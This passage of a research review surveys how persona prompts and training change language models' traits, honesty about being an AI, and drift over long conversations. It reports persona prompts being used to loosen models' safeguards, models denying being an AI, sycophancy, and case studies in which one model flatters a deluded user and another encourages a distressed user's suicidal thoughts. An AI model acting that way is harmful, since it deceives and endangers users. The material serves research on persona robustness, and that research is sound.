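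A yes-or-no outcome has the opposite problem. If each data point records whether the model changed its answer, and the usual rate of switching is 30%, a coefficient of 0.03 corresponds to a rate of about 31% with the persona. But the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three ways of writing the persona, and at least one had a clearly significant effect. On the same assumptions, 0.32 would raise the rate from 30% to about 45%, which is not negligible. The wording of the persona may therefore matter more than the headline result suggests.

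The experiment also used personas only to make agreeable models more agreeable. It included no disagreeable persona, so it can't show whether a stubborn or callous character would resist the user.

Links between traits and behaviour in people also may not hold in models. An agreeable person may give way to avoid friction, whereas a chat model may do so because its post-training rewarded agreement with users, whatever character it is playing. A kind, trusting character could also reasonably stand by a moral judgment when someone objects. Other experiments have found links that differ from the human ones. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash played a cooperation game while moving around a shared space. Neurotic people tend to switch strategies often in such games, but the neurotic agents moved away from the others and switched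 slightly less than the rest.

*The Personality Illusion* compared traits with behaviour on five tasks in runs without trait personas. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a behaviour were significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in humans, where chance would give 50%. The mismatches varied with the trait, the task and the model, which suggests that chat models don't share a consistent personality structure of their own. If they did, the same associations should have been reversed across models. Some large models did better, and Qwen3 235B matched the human direction 82% of the time, so the weak overall result may partly reflect the small models in the sample.

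### Personality prompts and benchmark scores

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, found much larger effects. They put trait adjectives, mostly preceded by "extremely", in chat models' system prompts. They then gave the models standard multiple-choice tests of general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), moral judgment (ETHICS) and knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (WMDP).

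| Persona | Test | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| High extraversion | TruthfulQA | −4.6 (GPT-4.1), −6.8 (Llama 4), −9.4 (Llama 3) |
| High neuroticism | ETHICS, common sense | −10.5 (Llama 3 70B) |
| Low conscientiousness | Safety tests | −20 to −40 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | ETHICS, common sense | −26.4 (GPT-4.1), −22.0 (Llama 3 70B) |
| The same combination | MMLU | A loss of less than 3 |

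Prompting for low conscientiousness also lowered MMLU scores substantially. The prompt describes someone "extremely lazy", "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless", so the model may have been playing a person who would do badly in an exam. Fitz and colleagues raise the possibility that models with such personas underperform without having lost any ability.

They count the drop in WMDP score as a loss of safety, but a model that answers fewer questions about weapons correctly is, if anything, less dangerous. They test sycophancy by asking a factual question and then rejecting the model's answer. Their description of low conscientiousness includes "extremely unsure", and an unsure person would probably back down. In the Asch-style test of *The Personality Illusion*, by contrast, an adjective such as "kind" does not imply an answer.

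The combined persona in the last two rows is meant to resemble the dark triad, although high neuroticism is not typical of it. Fitz and colleagues argue that this persona makes the model less ethical without making it less able, so an attacker could use it to get competent help from a model with worse values. But the persona includes low conscientiousness, which greatly lowered MMLU scores when it was the only trait in the prompt. Perhaps the other adjectives diluted its effect, as happened when Serapio-García and colleagues set five traits at once. If so, adding up the effects of single traits won't predict the effects of a full profile.

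All these figures come from one prompt wording. A prompt that asked for a middling level of agreeableness raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score by 9.2 points, which is more than high extraversion lowered it. Some of the smaller effects in the table could therefore come from adding any such prompt, whatever trait it describes. This is less likely to explain the large drops in moral judgment, but those come from questions that a model can answer in character. A model that is told to be callous and picks the callous option has followed its instructions, much as it does on a questionnaire.

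### Why the results differ

One explanation is that a persona changes behaviour mainly when its description names something the model can do. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested this in three text games with the same rules but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. At each turn, the model could read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. Three chat models played 1,890 sessions with ten personas based on learning styles, such as "methodical" or "big-picture".

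The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how much models read, talked and tested as the persona did. Models talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story. In two of the three stories the favoured action tended to go with failure, so this was usually not a sensible adaptation. Wang and colleagues attribute these patterns to associations in the pretraining text, though they did not test base models.

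The personas still mattered within a single story. With Llama 3.1 70B in the disease game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But a classifier trained to recognise personas from their behaviour in one game recognised them in another 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The personas that did carry over had descriptions that suggested an action. For example, someone who "prefers learning through conversation" talks more in any story. When Wang and colleagues rewrote one such persona in abstract terms but kept its psychological meaning, its consistency across stories fell by 95%.

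This would explain much of the conflict. *The Personality Illusion* used trait keywords that do not specify whether to switch sides in a moral dilemma or how many cards to turn over. In economic games, though, an agreeable persona comes close to an instruction to cooperate, because cooperativeness is part of agreeableness and "cooperative" is one of the adjectives in the nine-level method. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which agreeable personas could lead GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some researchers now deliberately choose concrete descriptions. For a study of the dictator game, *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) used sentences such as "You have a short temper, reacting aggressively if someone misbehaves" rather than "You are ill-tempered and quarrelsome".

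These results fit the theory that chat models treat a persona prompt as just another instruction. If the prompt instead evoked a whole character, the character's traits should also show in situations the prompt doesn't mention. A life story might evoke a character better than a list of adjectives, because it shows how a person behaves, but none of these experiments used one.

### Trained preferences against prompts

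Training can give a model a disposition without a description in the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained four chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 12,159 pairs of answers. Half of the trained versions learned to favour "Thinking" answers, which stress logic and consistency, and half learned to favour "Feeling" answers, which stress values and relationships. These are the two sides of one Myers-Briggs choice. (The paper calls the unaltered models "Base", but they are chat models.)

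On a questionnaire, prompts had a larger effect than training. Models prompted toward Feeling chose the Feeling answer 87 to 96% of the time, and those prompted toward Thinking chose it 2 to 9% of the time. Models trained toward Feeling chose it 54 to 83% of the time, and those trained toward Thinking chose it 30 to 41% of the time. Yet training clearly changed how models acted. In conversations about film recommendations, the Llama 3.2 3B model trained toward Feeling asked for more information in 74.8% of its replies, and the one trained toward Thinking did so in 5.9%.

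Liu and colleagues then prompted each trained model to show the opposite preference and made 138 comparisons with the unaltered model. In 73.9% of them, the trained model's behaviour still differed from the unaltered model's in the direction of the training. They conclude that prompts do not easily override trained tendencies.

The percentage says nothing about how much of the trained effect was left. In one task, the model chooses between slot-machine-like options after seeing one result from the first and three from the second. Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine at these rates:

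| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | No personality prompt | Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained toward Feeling | 31.3% | 66.3% |

The paper counts this as a retained preference because 66.3% is still below 74.3%. But training had created a gap of 43 points, and giving both versions the same prompt reduced it to 12.3 points, removing more than two-thirds of the trained difference. In choices between lotteries, the prompt reversed the difference. The same Feeling version chose the riskier lottery 69.7% of the time without a prompt and 24.4% with one, compared with 54.5% for the unaltered model.

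So a prompt can change decisions considerably, which appears to conflict with *The Personality Illusion*. The wording may again explain this, because the Thinking prompt told the model to "make decisions using objective logic and consistency", which applies directly to a choice between lotteries. The size of the change also depended on the model's starting point. The same prompt moved the trained model by 35 points on the machine task but the unaltered model by only 4.3.

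### Identity and values

A model can also claim to be a character without acting on that character's values. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. Persona-adoption depth is high if the model introduces itself as the character, denies being an AI or playing a role, and keeps this up when asked to stop. Value drift is high if the model complies with harmful requests or expresses harmful aims, for instance when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The test has 30 items, some of which count toward neither score, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers.

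Berczi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B as Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort.

| How the model got the persona | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Further training | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
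| A system prompt that also says to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All these versions claim to be Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with biographical examples refused in the Assistant's usual words, while the one with the full system prompt gave advice in the villain's voice. The last two rows show that the name alone produced most of the identity but little of the behavior. Three other prompts, which told the model to stay in character or answer as Voldemort would, gave a value drift of 0.56 to 0.66. An experiment that only names a character may therefore underestimate how much a persona prompt can change the model's behavior.

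A model can also adopt a persona's identity deeply but show little value drift because the persona is harmless. Marie Curie, for example, scores near zero on value drift however well the model plays her, because the measure only registers harm. No persona in the study had high value drift without a deep identity, but the items were not designed to detect a model that becomes more selfish while still calling itself an assistant.

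*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found a similar split between the identity a model states and what it believes. Llama 3.3 70B always identified as the historical figure in its system prompt, but its internal signals of which statements are true changed little.

With a system prompt, persona-adoption depth was 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude rarely refused questions about its identity, but it usually kept its identity as an assistant when answering them. It identified as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training explains Claude's behavior.

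This measure combines skill at portraying a character with willingness to deny being an AI, so a low score doesn't mean that Claude can't portray Voldemort. A developer could easily want the skill without the denial. In one item, the model is asked to step out of character and say who it is, speaking as the language model. A model that answered honestly would lose points even if its portrayal of the character had been excellent.

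The numbers are also rough. Most come from eight samples per question, although increasing this to 32 for the main Voldemort versions changed little. The phrasing of the questions had a much larger effect. A trained Voldemort justified knowing modern facts in 94% of cases with leading questions, but in 55% with open ones. The rate at which the model described itself as a subordinate aide fell from 80% with leading questions to zero with open ones. The published scores use the open questions. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same scores for four versions of Voldemort, so GPT-4.1 was probably not favouring its own answers.

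### Forms of resistance

Chat models resist personas in at least four ways. In the invented example below, the prompt is to play a callous manager whose employee wants a day off for a funeral.

| Form of resistance | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm not comfortable playing this character." |
| Keeping the assistant identity | "As an AI, I don't manage anyone, but a callous manager might say no." |
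| Softened content | "That's awkward timing, but I suppose we can manage." |
| Voice without values | "Funerals, always funerals. Fine. Take the whole week, with pay." |

Only the refusal is obvious in the data. An experimenter who measures style would give the last reply the maximum score, and one who records only the decision would count the last two replies as the same.

Refusal depends on the request as much as on the character. GPT-4.1 readily plays Voldemort, but in the test by Popa and colleagues it left over a third of the items unanswered when told to fake a bad profile. *Personascope* also includes a mystical persona called Spiral, which GPT-4o adopted deeply (0.81) while refusing all 40 harmful requests in Spiral's voice. A model can therefore refuse a request while playing a role, as well as refuse to play the role.

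**Whether a model keeps its assistant identity** varies widely between models and with small changes in the prompt. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open chat models how they had acquired their knowledge, along with similar questions. With no persona, the models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% of answers. Given the persona of a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, musician or business owner, they did so in 36.2%, and some described medical training they never had. Individual models averaged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and model size explained very little of the variation.

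Diep then varied the neurosurgeon prompt, which had originally led to disclosure in 22.7% of answers. Disclosure rose to 66.6% with an added line telling the model to be truthful when asked what it really is, but only to 26.2% with a general instruction to prioritise honesty. Replacing "You are" with "You are roleplaying as" lowered it to 12.4%, even though that wording describes the role as a pretence. Prompt wording may also explain why Llama 3.3 70B seems to keep to its persona so firmly in *Personascope*. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the same model took on human roles readily but, when asked directly, answered that it was a large language model and also an engineer.

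There is less evidence than one might expect that chat models soften what a persona says. They reach very low agreeableness on questionnaires, and in the villain scenes of Yi and colleagues, models typically failed by making a schemer too openly hostile. However, an average can hide softening in some runs, and few studies report the distribution of individual runs.

**Voice without values** has the clearest support in *Personascope*, where GPT-4.1, given biographical examples, speaks as Voldemort but behaves almost like the Assistant. The unchanged sycophancy in *The Personality Illusion* may be a milder case, if agreeable characters should be expected to give in more often. Both results depend on the prompt, since telling the model to answer in character made it behave much more like Voldemort.

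The differences between developers are less clear. In *Personascope*, Anthropic's model resists mainly by keeping the assistant identity, while those of OpenAI and Meta take on the persona's identity and, with a strong prompt, some of its values. That comparison uses only one model from each company. Among open models, *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tested how well a classifier could tell which of 43 personas had written a post. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time overall, against 2.3% by chance. Posts from Google's Gemma were the easiest to classify, at 50.8%, with Mistral's Magistral also near the top. OpenAI's gpt-oss was at 33.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen was last. This ranking may reflect topics more than character, because a persona who often mentions her bakery is easy to recognise even if her opinions are mild.

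These companies' models also differ in pretraining text, size and chat format. To attribute Claude's resistance to its post-training, a researcher would have to give the same characters to Claude's base model, written as text the model can continue. Anthropic has not released that base model, and OpenAI has not released the one behind GPT-4.1.

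## How induced personas hold up over long conversations

Most persona experiments score a single reply or a short exchange, but a simulated patient or student has to stay in character for much longer. The persona often changes during a long conversation, which researchers call drift. Nearly all the evidence comes from chat models, which tend to shift gradually back toward their Assistant persona.

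### How to measure drift

To test whether a persona lasts, an experimenter can stop the conversation at set points and give the model a questionnaire. This works best in a separate copy of the conversation, since the questions could otherwise remind the model of its persona. Alternatively, a judge can rate what the persona says in each stretch of dialogue. *SPASM* (2026) repeats open questions, such as what motivates the persona at this stage of life, and measures how much the meaning of each answer differs from the first.

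These methods can show that a persona has changed. To find out what it is changing into, the experimenter also needs scores from the same model with no persona, taken at the same point in a conversation, because the default Assistant can drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) found this drift in long coding sessions, and *The Assistant Axis* found it in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

Suppose a persona is very disagreeable and has average openness. The table gives invented averages over ten conversations for three possible outcomes at turn 15.

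| | Agreeableness | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile, and persona at turn 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| No persona, turn 15 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Persona at turn 15, if only noise | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Persona at turn 15, if returning to the default | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Persona at turn 15, if answering almost at random | 2.9 | 3.0 |

If scores from single conversations have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two ten-conversation averages has a standard error of about 0.18. Changes of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be chance, but a change of 1.4 could not. A return to the default Assistant moves both agreeableness and openness about halfway to their no-persona scores. Almost random answers raise agreeableness just as much, because random answers average about 3, but they leave openness unchanged. An experimenter who measured only agreeableness would mistake them for a return to the Assistant.

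Detecting drift in a single conversation requires a larger change in score than detecting it in an average. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) calculated the standard deviation of the first scores across 25 undisturbed conversations per model. It was about 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 54, and they counted only changes at least that large as drift.

### Reversion to the default

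*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) compared personas with both the target character and the model's default behavior. Seven chat models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, in others. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut.

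The Big Five scores moved away from the characters' profiles and toward those of the same models with no persona, especially in the practical dialogues. Phrases typical of a character also became rarer, while phrases typical of the models with no persona, such as "As an AI", became more common. Random answers would not explain this change in wording. By the last round, a pattern-finding program could identify 41% fewer phrases that distinguished the personas from the models with no persona.

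The Assistant's values also returned. At the start, the personas complied with harmful requests more often than the default Assistant, but they refused them more and more often as the dialogues went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, gave advice on hurting someone when asked at the start but refused when asked after 102 rounds.

Larger models lost less of the persona, though even the largest lost some. But Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), who tested nine models in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had reported that larger models drifted more. The models in that study talked to each other, so some of the drift may be adaptation to the partner, which larger models could be better at.

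A repeated questionnaire can miss drift that a listener would notice. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five chat models play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The student either talked freely with a friend about the school day or answered fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework. The table shows how much scores, on a scale from 0 to 36, changed between turns 3 and 9 for students with strong symptoms.

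| | Student's own questionnaire | Ratings by model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | +0.1 | −4.0 |
| Fixed questions | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The same group's *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in seven chat models. The judges' ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The persona may not have weakened in these conversations. The judges saw only what the student said, and the student has fewer chances to show inattention when the conversation moves away from schoolwork. A change of subject is less likely to explain the results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, because their test questions stayed the same. However, fixed questions keep returning the conversation to the same subject, so they would hide any fading that depends on the topic.

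The default's score also depends on the measure. A model told only that it was a student scored 18.2 on the questionnaire, about the same as a persona with moderate symptoms, but 4.4 in the judges' ratings of its writing. Comparing a persona's behaviour with the default's questionnaire score would therefore be very misleading about where the persona was heading.

### A prompt, a weight change and an activation limit

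In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) tested whether other ways of changing a trait last longer than a prompt. They tried to make the chat model Llama 3.1 8B less open using either a system prompt, a low-rank adapter (a small trained change to the model's weights) or activation capping (which limits part of the model's internal activity). A model judge rated its openness over 15-turn conversations.

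The system prompt, the adapter and the cap all lowered openness. With the system prompt, the score then drifted back toward the unaltered model's, but with the adapter or the cap it stayed low for all 15 turns. This is probably because the prompt is fixed text in a growing transcript, whereas the adapter and the cap act on every new token. Since the chat model was evidently able to stay low in openness, the drift seems to come from the prompt losing its influence.

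The experiment was small, with one trait, one model and two sets of ten conversations per condition. The unaltered model's openness also varied a lot. Baines and colleagues did not make the three methods equally strong, so a more forceful prompt's effect might have lasted longer.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to keep to whatever persona the prompt describes. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this with simulated chat partners, students and therapy patients. Their main measure is prompt-to-line consistency:

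C = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> J(P, r<sub>t</sub>)

P is the persona prompt, r<sub>t</sub> is the speaker's line at turn t and T is the number of lines. J is a model judge's verdict, which is 1 if the line fits the persona and 0 if it contradicts it. Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict none of the speaker's earlier ones. Q&A consistency is the share of questions about the persona that the model answers correctly as the conversation goes on.

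The measures can give conflicting results. In one dialogue, a character whose prompt says he grew up in Wisconsin claims to have grown up in the Pacific Northwest. If he then reminisces about the mountains there, his remark is consistent with his earlier claim but contradicts the prompt.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, already a chat model, with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward for each line.

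| Simulated person | Consistency before | Consistency after | Relative rise | Fall in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 58.5% | 95% |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.99 | 20.6% | 97% |
| Therapy patient | 0.66 | 0.90 | 37.6% | 72% |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction in inconsistency as over 55%, but that figure seems to come from the 58.5% rise in consistency. Inconsistency fell by much more.

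Only some of this gain came from preventing drift. Before training, the patient's consistency fell from 0.74 in 10-line dialogues to 0.57 in 60-line ones, while the chat partner's rose from 0.49 to 0.71, so the chat partner's mistakes mostly didn't come from gradually losing the persona. Training raised the patient's consistency at every length and reduced its decline, so that it fell only from 0.95 to 0.88.

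The reward has two limitations for personality research. The judge checks for contradictions, so a bland line that anyone could say will usually pass, and a callous persona could become merely dull and still score close to 1. The judge can also penalise believable change. For example, it marked down a patient who hides his feelings for finally admitting to his therapist that he was afraid of being exposed, though a real patient might well do the same. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats identity as fixed.

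Consistency across tasks is a separate problem. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, had five chat models answer surveys, write essays and social media posts, and chat in the same persona. A judge labelled the traits in the written texts, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels:

H = −Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x) log P(x) / log |X|

P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and |X| is the number of possible labels. If all responses to a persona prompt get the label "introvert", H is 0. H is about 0.47 if one response in ten gets "extravert" instead, and 1 if the labels split evenly. A model that is always agreeable when asked to be antagonistic also gets 0, so Reusens and colleagues also checked which traits appeared.

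Happy, sad and occupational personas were generally more consistent than those defined by Big Five traits. The models had the most trouble staying antagonistic, careless or neurotic, which are the traits least like the Assistant's. However, the longest conversations in the study contained only two replies from the persona, so a trait that appears in some tasks but not others is not evidence of drift.

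### Why personas fade

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had pairs of chatbots with different personas talk to each other, and found significant drift in Llama 2 70B within eight rounds. Attention determines how strongly each earlier token affects the next one. The system prompt's share of it shrinks as the conversation grows, which was an early explanation for the drift. A later version of the paper, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), proposes split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share from π to π<sup>k</sup>, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%.

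If fading attention is the cause, repeating the persona late in the conversation should help. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations in which four chat models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, again played students with ADHD. The table shows judges' ratings on the scale from 0 to 54. Rows that cover two intervention schedules give both results.

| Intervention | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
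|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | 26.9, 26.6 | 10.9, 10.6 | 22%, 27% |
| Full persona prompt again | 26.3, 26.2 | 13.2, 12.9 | 35%, 38% |
| Instruction about specific symptoms | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating the full prompt slowed the decline but did not stop it, even though this put the persona right next to the reply. It may have done so little because each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply. The specific instructions worked best, but they told the model which symptoms to show more or less of, using the same list that the judges scored, so they may have corrected the score more than they restored the character.

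In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, personas faded faster in practical dialogues than in interviews, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens, so length alone does not explain the fading. This fits the idea that the model uses its earlier replies as evidence about who is speaking. A helpful reply, such as a recipe, sounds like the Assistant, so each one would make the model more likely to write the next reply as the Assistant.

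The best evidence that the conversation itself can maintain a persona comes from a software fault. Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else after a series of automated status checks. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced this change to the software, which had sent the persona prompt only on the first turn, and then varied the conditions.

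| Persona in the system prompt | Preceding exchange | Agents that spoke of Paul as someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 1 to 15 status checks | 0 of 20 |
| First turn only | 1 status check | 8 of 10 |
| First turn only | 15 status checks | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | Conversation with a person, rich in persona detail | 0 of 20 |

Without the prompt, agents kept the Paul persona when the conversation was full of his character, but usually lost it after just one impersonal exchange. Varying the number of status checks from 1 to 15 made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that agents lose the persona through a slow build-up of evidence. Restoring the prompt brought Paul back in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it. Some agents without the prompt chatted normally but said they were Claude when asked directly, so a conversation can seem normal even after the persona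 is gone.

The model's own replies also can't fully explain why personas fade. In the interviews, the early replies were in character, which should have strengthened the persona, but it still faded.

The other speaker may also cause the persona to drift. Abdulhai and colleagues report that simulated patients with depression are often "cured" after a few kind words from the therapist, and cite earlier work in which simulated students were easily persuaded to adopt a different learning style. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study of groups of models in which instructions to debate made personas less stable. But persuasion is not necessary for drift, since the ratings in *Stable Personas* fell even though the partner only listened and asked simple questions.

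An experimenter could separate these causes by changing one part of a long transcript at a time. Rewriting only the model's replies to be in character would test the effect of its own words. Rewriting only the partner's turns would test the partner's influence, and moving the persona prompt to the end would test the effect of its position.

### Drift in base models

No study seems to have measured drift in a base model and its chat version under the same conditions. A base model has no default Assistant persona to return to, but it can stop writing as the same person. Some of Kang and colleagues' narrators changed their home state or lapsed into computer code. Different runs might drift in different directions, which could leave the average trait score unchanged while the spread grew. Comparing averages would miss this, so the judge would also have to check whether each stretch of text still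 sounds like the same person.

A matched test could start a base model and a chat model from the same long plain-text interview and ask both the same questions, including practical ones. The chat model should also be tested in its usual format. If a base model playing a rude man gives enough polite, useful answers, the transcript may start to resemble an assistant's, and the base model could drift the same way as the chat model without any post-training.

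Baines and colleagues came closest to such a comparison when they applied their adapters to models made by blending the weights of a base model and its chat version. The adapters still changed the traits of a blend that was 25% of the way from base to chat. The effect weakened in blends closer to the base model, though those blends may simply have stopped answering the questionnaire properly. The 15-turn conversations used only the chat model. Repeating them on the blends, with judges rating the text, could show whether the return to the default grows stronger as the share of post-trained weights increases.

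## What model internals show about personas before and after post-training

Questionnaires and transcripts record only what a model writes, so some researchers also measure its internal state while it plays a character. *The Assistant Axis* does this for both chat and base models. Its results suggest that the Assistant developed from helpful human characters that models learn in pretraining. They don't show how freely a base model can play other characters, because the main comparison used text that a chat model had written.

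### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. Just as two numbers give a position on a map, a longer list gives a position in a space with more dimensions. If the activations lie in one region when a model writes kind replies and in another when it writes cruel ones, an arrow from the centre of the kind region to the centre of the cruel region is a direction for cruelty.

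Researchers can measure how far the model's activations lie along this direction as it writes new text. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations, then check whether the text becomes crueller. Steering gives stronger evidence than measurement, because a direction might accompany cruel text without affecting it. Berg and Lulla used a form of steering when they strengthened dark-triad features in Llama 3.3 70B.

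Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity near 0, so even 0.6 is strong.

### Building the Assistant Axis

The study used three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded in six steps:

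1. **Choose the roles.** With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"
2. **Collect responses.** Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gives 1,200 responses per role. Another 1,200 responses, with a neutral system prompt or none, recorded the default Assistant.
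3. **Filter them.** A model judge sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI) and no role-play. The researchers kept a role if it had at least ten responses in either of the first two groups, and a role with enough of both counted twice.
4. **Average the activations.** The average over all the tokens in a role's responses, taken at a middle layer, is its role vector. Averaging over so many questions largely cancels out the subject of any single answer.
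5. **Find the main differences.** Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the role vectors differ most, which is the first component. Each later component captures as much of the remaining difference as possible, at right angles to those before it.
6. **Calculate the axis.** The Assistant Axis points from the average role to the default Assistant:

axis = a<sub>default</sub> − (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub>

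Here a<sub>default</sub> is the average activation of the default Assistant, r<sub>i</sub> is the vector for full role-play of role i, and N is the number of such vectors.

Four components accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The table shows some of the most extreme roles on Llama's first three components.

| Component | One end | Other end | Default Assistant |
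|---|---|---|---|
| First | ghost, hermit, wraith | consultant, reviewer, evaluator | At the consultant end |
| Second | avatar, swarm, hive | teenager, amateur, fool | In between |
| Third | idealist, survivor, blogger | robot, mathematician, virus | In between |

The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with role positions correlating above 0.92 between models. On a scale where the two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of this component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer.

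The choice of roles may explain part of this result, since a list with more shopkeepers and fewer ghosts could have produced a different first component. The analysis also mixed full and partial role-play, so the component may partly reflect how completely the model stopped identifying itself as an AI. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, the default Assistant did not lie at either end of the first component. The researchers therefore recommend calculating the axis by subtraction rather than using the first component.

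They repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. In Llama, the first component ran from diplomatic and supportive to petty and bitter. In Gemma and Qwen, it ran from calm and methodical to edgy and mercurial. In Big Five terms, the Assistant's end combines high agreeableness, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism. This may help explain why Reusens and colleagues found antagonistic, careless and neurotic personas the hardest to keep consistent, since each requires moving away from the Assistant.

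### Steering chat models away from the Assistant

The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering the chat models as the models played 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. These roles are useful because a chat model often takes them on while still calling itself an AI. The test questions included "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?"

Steering away from the Assistant made all three models take on the roles more fully. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist, its original answer was that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering its answer was that it was born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. With much stronger steering, the models tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, which is unsuitable for realistic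 characters. This suggests that the far end of the axis is a distinct style rather than a neutral state from which a model can take on any character.

Steering toward the Assistant had the opposite effect. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful persona with a question that such a person would answer with harmful advice. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to 65 to 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when asked the questions without the persona. Steering toward the Assistant lowered the rate considerably, usually because the models gave harmless advice on the same subject rather than refusing.

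The axis measures distance from the Assistant, not malice. The researchers also had Qwen play each role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. Qwen tended to give more harmful answers when it was farther from the Assistant, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A chat model could therefore move far along the axis without becoming more callous.

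### Conversations that pull the Assistant away

The researchers measured drift in the three chat models without a persona prompt by having Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations for each of four subjects.

The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding help and mostly did during writing help, although Gemma moved somewhat when users wanted a particular literary voice. All three moved much farther away in conversations with distressed users and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one longer case study, a user became convinced of having discovered a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen answered cautiously at first but ended by calling the user a pioneer, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. In another, Llama presented itself as a companion to a distressed user and eventually encouraged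 the user's suicidal thoughts.

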